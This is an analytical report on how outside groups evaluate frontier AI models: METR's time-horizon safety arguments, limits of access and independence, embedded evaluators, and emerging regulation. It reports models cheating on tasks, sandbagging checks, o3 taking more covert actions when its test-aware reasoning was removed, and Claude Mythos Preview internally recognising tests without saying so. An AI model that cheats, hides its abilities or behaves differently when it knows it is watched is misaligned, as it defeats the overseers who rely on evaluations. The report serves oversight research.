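METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's system card reports that METR tentatively concluded the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities or sabotage AI development, or to survive and spread on its own. METR expected these conclusions to hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5.

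GPT-5's measured horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. This fit the trend and seemed far below what the dangers would require. METR also had better evidence of inability than a low average, because it identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that these failures reflected real limits. An automated monitor searched the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, although people reading the traces saw that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

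For the premises that METR could not establish through testing, OpenAI gave assurances similar to those it later gave for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also said that the measured abilities were consistent with the amount of compute used in training. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. The argument is therefore weaker for readers who trust OpenAI less.

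For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR replaced the allowance for one more improvement with a forecast for the next six months. The old wording was somewhat circular, because the claim did not cover a model that improved by more than the allowed amount. In the new argument, METR took the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, made a deliberately aggressive extrapolation, and compared the extrapolated ability with what the dangers would require.

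To extrapolate, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It then projected that growth forward, assuming OpenAI had already had the model for 60 days, since a company may use a model internally before releasing it. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed most other ways of extrapolating would stay below 20 hours.

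METR considered 20 hours too little for either danger. At that level, an agent would still fail more than half the time at longer projects, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. METR also expected agents to do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. To speed up research tenfold, agents would need almost no supervision, because if people spent even 10% of the original working time checking an agent's code, the speed-up could not exceed tenfold, however fast the agent was. An agent trying to survive on its own would need to be very reliable while banks and police tried to stop it.

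The least certain step is inferring danger from a time horizon in hours, because nobody has observed the horizon at which either danger begins. There was also little direct evidence on long projects. METR tried two that would take a person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. Three of the five attempts used an earlier version of the model. Five failures alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

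METR's conclusion still holds after its checks, but by a smaller margin than its report suggests. Removing seven faulty tasks would raise the worst case proportionally to about 17 hours, still below 20. If METR also counted successes from cheating, the measured horizon would be about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR says that this "still seems far from concerning", but the same proportional adjustment would put the six-month worst case at about 26 hours. METR is right not to credit cheating as honest work, so its conclusion stands, but it depends on how METR scored 14 runs.

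Evidence on whether the model had made an honest attempt was also limited. METR searched only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging. For some of them, it used a monitor that had previously caught 79% of artificial examples. METR therefore relied more on the agreement between the score, other benchmarks, OpenAI's expectations and the trend.

The forecast held for GPT-5.4. The horizon that METR published for that model in April 2026 was below the worst case, as was the higher estimate from before METR removed cheating. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March was at least 16 hours. Anthropic's results do not refute the forecast, because METR had forecast only OpenAI's models and had since changed its tasks. However, they show that a worst case calculated from one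 company's past cannot serve as a limit for the whole industry.

### When the tasks run out

Estimating a time horizon from a fitted curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent succeeded at every task, a horizon of 100 hours would fit the results at least as well as one of 50, and one of 1,000 hours at least as well as either, so the data would set only a lower bound. Real agents still fail some tasks, but when they fail only a few of the longest ones, there is very little evidence for the upper end of the interval.

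The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR as saying that the high upper end of the model's estimate did not reflect its actual ability, because the suite had too few long tasks. METR then expanded the suite, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in it. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), this made it unclear whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress was real or a statistical artefact. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the estimate for a later model, Mythos Preview.

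| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR wrote "at least 16 hours" because it considers longer measurements unreliable with that suite. The phrase can be misread as a guaranteed minimum, but the interval begins at 8.5 hours, so the results are compatible with a horizon well below 16. A cautious reader would take 8.5 hours as the statistical lower bound for the setup METR tested, and would not treat 55 hours as a reliable upper bound. The interval also doesn't account for gains that better elicitation might have produced after METR's limited testing period.

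METR checked how much higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a model could score on its tasks. It calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the tasks that seemed faulty. METR warned that this was too high, because it selected the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results. Even so, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was far enough below it that METR expected a better model could have scored higher.

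An evaluator could not repeat METR's earlier safety argument for Mythos Preview. That argument began with a measured horizon and kept the worst case six months later below 20 hours, but the interval for Mythos Preview already extended to 55 hours. This doesn't show that the model was dangerous, but the evaluator would need other evidence of safety, such as failures on longer tasks or strong safeguards. The 16-hour ceiling applies only to METR's earlier suite, because the one it introduced in November 2026 has much longer tasks. Longer tasks alone would not have settled GPT-5.6 Sol's result, which also depended on how METR scored cheating.

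### A faulty statement and a better one

Suppose evaluators test an invented model on a simulated network attack and it fails every time. A faulty report might read:

> Model X cannot carry out network attacks. It failed all 30 attempts in a realistic test, so it is safe to release.

The same results support this statement:

> The evaluators tested a version of Model X that does not refuse harmful requests, at its highest reasoning setting, on one simulated attack of 25 steps. The attack takes a specialist about 15 hours, and the network has no active defenders. The model ran in the ReAct scaffold with a terminal and compaction. Each of the 30 independent runs had a budget of 50 million tokens, which cost about \$100. No run completed the attack, so the success rate for this setup is below about 9.5% per run with 95% confidence. The best run completed 17 steps. Average progress was still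 rising at 50 million tokens, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. The evaluators read every transcript and the model's reasoning, and found no refusals, cheating, broken tools or signs of deliberate underperformance. They tried one other scaffold, which did worse on practice tasks, and did not fine-tune the model.

The better version contains most of what OpenAI wants reports to include: the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation and the checks on validity. It also says that progress was still rising at 10 million tokens, which suggests that a larger budget might have raised the result above zero. That would have been less likely if progress had levelled off. In AISI's simulated attacks, agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, well beyond the usual budgets.

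The faulty version leaves out the 17 completed steps, so its readers would not learn that the agent got more than halfway, or that an attacker who could do the last eight steps might not need the agent to finish. It also generalises from one failed attack to all network attacks, then draws a conclusion about the safety of a release, which depends on the model's other abilities and its safeguards too.

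If the evaluators believe that Model X really is incapable of the attack, they can add that as a separate judgement, with a probability and a date. For instance, they might estimate a 10% chance that a skilled team with a month and \$100,000 would complete the attack with Model X before the end of the year. Another team could then attempt the attack.

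## Access and independence of the evaluators

The evaluators of Model X could write a precise report because its developer gave them a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests and let them read the model's reasoning. Evaluators' access is what they are allowed to see and do. Their independence depends on who pays them, who chooses the questions and who controls what they publish. Evaluators often have to give up some independence to get more access. Anyone can test a released product and publish whatever they find, but they see only what customers see. Evaluators who work inside the company see much more, but they normally sign an agreement that lets the company remove confidential information from their report.

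### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level defines what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Even AL1 goes well beyond ordinary public use, which the table includes for comparison.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What the results can support |
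|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Prompts to the released product | Published documents | After release only | Claims about the product with its safeguards on |
| AL1 | Versions from several stages of training, a version without refusals, reasoning traces, filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Basic assurance that there are no obvious dangers |
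| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probability of each token, the filters' responses | Also tool settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | A more reliable estimate of what determined users could elicit |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator chooses | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | The best available estimate of the model's limits, and a check on the developer's own claims |

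More access supports stronger conclusions because evaluators can rule out more explanations for a failure. At AL1 they can rule out refusals and filters. At AL2 they can also test whether a little training removes the failure. At AL3 they can look for signs inside the model that it is holding back, though even then a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability.

Access to token probabilities mainly reduces the number of runs an evaluator needs. If a model gives the correct letter on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator who asks 20 times gets an estimate with a margin of about 20 percentage points either way, while one who can see the token probabilities can read the 30% directly. Token probabilities help much less with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the computer responds.

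None of the levels requires the developer to hand over the weights. Evaluators can study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, through the kind of controlled API used for fine-tuning or on the developer's premises.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public reports, so they may have missed private arrangements. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for releases with a large jump in ability, and they think developers could already offer AL2 without much risk. They also warn that one kind of access is a poor substitute for another. An evaluator with one week, for example, would have little time to use a detailed description of the training data.

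### What evaluators have received

External evaluators have often had less access than AL1. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 working days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 working days, or full access to the internals of a closed model.

Evaluators now receive the final model more often than they used to. ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 when it ran its tests, and METR did not have the final o1. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys companies' safety practices, that it had given evaluators early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. METR also had the final GPT-5.6 Sol.

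Evaluators have also begun to get access to models that companies use only internally, which may be more capable than any model on sale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to those models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Evaluators sometimes work from documents and conversations instead of tests. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and let METR interview key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators can use such material to judge a company's argument, but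 can't independently confirm everything in it.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research wrote *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. The paper argues that evaluators who see only a model's outputs and reasoning can no longer tell whether the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

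In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo edited the model's reasoning, which an evaluator with ordinary API access could not have done. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model was aware of being evaluated but didn't say so in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested, in this model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

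Apollo therefore wants external evaluators to have access to at least the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. If a company can make a model less aware of tests, external evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get functionally equivalent access to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that external evaluators don't need it. This proposal is the easiest to defend because the company has already built the tools and treated them as useful.

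The evidence is strongest for tests of tendencies. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a network may learn more from fine-tuning, which can reveal abilities that prompts miss, than from reading activations. Apollo also goes further than its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that awareness always affects the results, since the figure is only 6.5% of cases. The methods for reading activations can also be wrong, and only Anthropic could run them on its own models. Outsiders with the same access could at least check its figures.

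### Security and trade secrets

Deeper access makes it easier to steal or copy a model. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out details of a model's design, such as its size, from token probabilities. With activations and training signals, they might reconstruct some of its weights. Studying the filters or fine-tuning the model can also teach someone how to defeat the safeguards. A long evaluation may also delay a release.

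Companies can reduce these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents. These measures are less effective at protecting ideas than files, because an evaluator who works with several companies may take what they learned at one to the next without copying anything. Companies have told evaluators that they worry about this.

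A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. For example, a new architecture, the model's internal design, could be a large commercial advantage, but it could also determine whether people can still read the model's reasoning. An evaluator who is not allowed to see the architecture has to rely on the company's account of what it changes.

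### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work within a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic expects these evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. This access lets them check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which they could not do by testing a finished model.

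Small trials took place before the companies publicly adopted the idea. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a pilot at OpenAI with one researcher each. Reuters reports that the two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on site with an escort, using OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

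In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

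Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training.

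Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

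Von Arx seems right to criticise the word "employee". Colleagues often mention problems that an assessor would not have known to ask about, and an assessor who has to request each conversation will hear about fewer of them. But access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records goes far beyond what evaluators had in 2025.

### Who chooses the questions

Independence also depends on who decides what to investigate. OpenAI describes its earlier external evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. But in September 2026 it published four areas that it wants assessors to cover and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

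In METR's new assessment, OpenAI selected the training run, and METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. METR may find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but it would not find a problem that appeared only in another run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine also objects that OpenAI can often approve individual team members. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the limits it cites come from the companies' own announcements.

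### Who controls publication

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, METR says the two sides informally understood that the review would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone. METR was also free to publish any part that relied only on information that had since become public.

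OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. That could have included conclusions based on the version without safeguards, the raw reasoning or the incidents OpenAI had shared. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had the same right over METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When the GPT-5 report came out, METR noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

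A company's right to approve an evaluator's report can affect what the public learns even if the company never uses it. Evaluators may write more cautiously when they know the company will read the draft. If a company did block a report, readers might never learn that it existed.

Later agreements have generally limited the company's control more clearly, as the table shows.

| Evaluation | Rules for publication |
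|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI reviews and approves the post |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | OpenAI receives a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI may redact sensitive information, and the evaluators may not independently disclose the redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
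| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic has no veto over findings but may require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The terms Anthropic gave METR differed from those it first sought. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

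The right to point out a redaction is important. If METR writes that Anthropic removed evidence important to a conclusion, readers know to trust the conclusion less or press Anthropic for an explanation. METR had already given readers similar information in its Frontier Risk Report, which stated that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood could not give readers this kind of information after the July pilot, although they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

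An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement lets it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This protects the public from rumours and honest mistakes. But an employee's account of a problem may stay private if OpenAI won't confirm it and no document proves it. Apollo can then say only that OpenAI declined, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

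OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. For a finding about the company's conduct, a delay mostly benefits the company, so it matters whether the agreement limits how long the delay can last.

### The October dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much evaluators depend on the employees who talk to them. In early October 2026, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang announced that OpenAI had fired them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

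OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an external safety researcher. Security officers who examined their phones found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with that person.

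The researchers dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which "was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of* (2026) reports that he denies leaking intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

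Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what the two sides have published. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, and a company protecting a secret has an obvious reason not to describe it.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, which counts against this. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak to outsiders, is harder to check and may matter more. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't know which conversations are safe. OpenAI's November rules on approved employees make this clearer, but they do so by narrowing the conversations evaluators can have.

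### Money and people

Accenture, a consulting company, will evaluate models inside Anthropic through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

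On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture's fee meets the letter's condition on payment as long as it does not depend on the result. But an evaluator that hopes for a renewal has some reason to be agreeable even when its fee is fixed. The condition on other business is harder to meet. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so to the extent that it sells services built on Anthropic's models, a damaging report could drive away customers.

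METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to pay for its work at Anthropic itself. This removes the most direct financial pressure. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an unpaid evaluator also needs the developer's permission to return, which the developer could withdraw after an unwelcome report.

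Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should give it less weight as an independent check.

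Pooled funding would weaken the link between a company and its evaluator. Each developer could pay into a fund according to its size, and a third party could assign the evaluators. But pooling would not quickly increase the number of qualified evaluators, and some already work with several developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo says it has worked on pre-release evaluations with all the leading companies. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced further hiring for the second half of the year, and Accenture and Anthropic say their investment is meant to expand capacity.

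Rules that protect independence and secrets can make the shortage worse. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. People who have trained large models are the most useful evaluators, but many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or may want to join one later. Strict rules on conflicts would exclude some of these candidates, who are among the best, but relaxing the rules would give critics like Sacks more to object to.

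### What a few guests can establish

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that embedded evaluators can provide assurance. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. Six people with an employee's access also receive the same large volume of documents as an employee, and may be unable to review them all.

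The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

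Darin Fredde of Ridge Security argues for embedded evaluators by comparing them to someone who sees how a student reached an answer, rather than only reviewing the homework. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this, because without deep internal access METR could not tell whether a later drop in cheating was real. The July pilot also revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that could not have been found by prompting a finished model.

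Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different findings. If an embedded evaluator finds a serious problem and can document it, it hardly matters that the team was small or that the company invited it. If the evaluator finds nothing, the weight of that result depends on how much the team examined, who chose it and what the company withheld. A report from six people who found no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety, much as one failed run is weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

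Evaluators could choose at random which training runs, incidents and employees to examine, so that the company couldn't steer them away from problems. A report that found no problems would then be more informative, without requiring a larger team. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. A developer that agreed to all of this would still choose its own evaluators, but readers could see how much those evaluators had been unable to check.

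## What evaluation results are used for in governance

An external evaluator's finding has no effect until someone with authority over the model, usually the developer, acts on it. The developer decides under a policy it wrote. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to regulate how developers write and follow these policies, but as of December 2026 no independent evaluator appears to have the power to stop a release.

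### From a threshold to a decision

In a policy usually called a safety framework, a developer describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises safeguards for models that have them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework uses the levels High and Critical. A model that reaches High in a field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

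Developers define these thresholds in words, so a test score alone may not show whether a model has crossed one. Suppose a developer's biology threshold is giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, and the developer monitors it with a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, on which specialists score 40%. A new model that scores 46% has beaten the specialists but hasn't necessarily crossed the threshold, because in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that scored well on written tests gave beginners no measurable help in completing the core tasks.

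How the developer responds to the 46% result depends on whether it requires proof that the model helps beginners or proof that it doesn't. It could treat the model as below the threshold until someone shows that beginners really benefit, and release it as planned. Or it could decide that it can no longer rule out such help, and treat the model as High. It would then need working filters and monitoring, and would have to delay the release if they weren't ready.

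Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. This caution was right because evaluations give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and a developer that waits for proof of danger will sometimes act too late.

Judgement can also replace the score, as when METR reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable time horizon. A framework that specified only a test and a pass mark would not have produced a conclusion in that case.

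### Four roles for an external evaluator

An outsider can enter this process at different points, with different amounts of power.

| Role | What the evaluator does | Whether it exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | Tests the model and reports what it did | Yes, mostly by agreement with developers |
| Checking the developer's tests | Reviews the company's methods, results and argument | Yes, in a small number of cases |
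| Certifying compliance | States whether the company has met a standard | Only beginning, through audit laws |
| Holding a veto | Blocks a release until satisfied | No independent evaluator has one |

Most of the work by METR, Apollo and AISI supplies evidence. METR's review of OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss belongs in the second row because OpenAI did the fine-tuning and METR criticised the method.

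Certification, unlike the first two roles, requires a standard set in advance. METR can report that an agent failed 30 attempts at a network attack without saying how many failures would be enough for certification, but a certifier has to specify the number. This is one reason to still take seriously AISI's view that the science is too young for certification, even though companies and legislators increasingly want outsiders to certify models.

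If an evaluator had a veto, developers could not ignore its findings, but they would have more reason to withhold unflattering information from it, and the evaluator would take the blame for every delay that turned out to be unnecessary. Legislators have so far preferred to leave the final decision to a public authority.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can use the results as evidence when deciding whether to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

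### Testing the model and auditing the company

Some rules require a developer to find out certain things about its model, and others require it to do what it promised. A developer can meet one kind of requirement without meeting the other.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running ten attempts at a simulated network attack, using a simple scaffold and a budget of one million tokens per attempt. All ten attempts fail. An auditor checks the records and correctly reports that the company followed its framework. But the model would have completed the attack with 50 million tokens. The audit examined the company's conduct and could not make up for the weak test in the framework.

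Conversely, an evaluator with a good scaffold might measure the model's hacking ability well but learn nothing about whether the company protects the weights from theft, as it also promised to do in its framework.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed provisions on model testing. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act requires all providers of such models to evaluate them, and those that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

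Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation. Under the code, they must reduce the risks of underestimating a model's abilities and of the model deceiving its testers, and their effort should match what people misusing the model could realistically manage. The code mentions larger computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning as ways to do this. Signatories must also add a safety margin for possible under-elicitation. These commitments cover much of what METR recommended in 2024.

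The code also calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own tests. A provider may do without them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable when there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, but it means a shortage of evaluators can remove the requirement just when demand for testing is highest. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so it has some part in how these rules develop.

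American state laws have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess dangerous abilities and how they use third parties in those assessments. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results and state how far third parties were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no third party tested the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is a similar transparency law.

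Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the Californian and New York laws by requiring independent third-party audits, so someone outside the company checks what it reports. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the other two laws.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Testing the model | Auditing the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
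| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Strong elicitation and, with exceptions, external evaluators | No annual outside audit | Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties for those with revenue above \$500 million | Publish methods, results and the part outsiders played | None | In force since January 2026 |
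| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Publish methods | None | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Transparency duties | Independent third-party audits | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No binding duty | Internal and external auditors, voluntarily | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with over $10^{26}$ operations, in three tiers | Third party assesses whether models will exceed thresholds | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Proposed and under revision |

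The White House accord has the widest support among American companies but is the least binding. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord's measures as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, although it left room for later regulation. Trump has called for "self-policing". A signatory that dismissed its auditors might be embarrassed by breaking a public promise, but it would not be breaking the law.

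### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create a separate profession of licensed evaluators. The bill also shows how hard it is to specify in law what decision should follow from an evaluation score.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes obligations that would grow with a developer's size. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. A "large" developer, with revenue above \$50 million and at least \$1 billion spent on AI development over the past three years, would also have to publish a framework and have its compliance independently audited each year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above \$5 billion and at least \$10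 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). Penalties could reach \$1 million per violation per day.

The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework. The IVO would assess whether the framework, the governance and the safeguards are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. In the earlier example of the million-token test, an auditor would have passed the company, but a competent IVO should object that the test was too weak.

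The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also calls for large developers to explain how they use a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed their thresholds. This is the provision closest to an external capability evaluation. The Act contains nothing comparable to the European code's commitments on elicitation, although the government could add minimum requirements by regulation.

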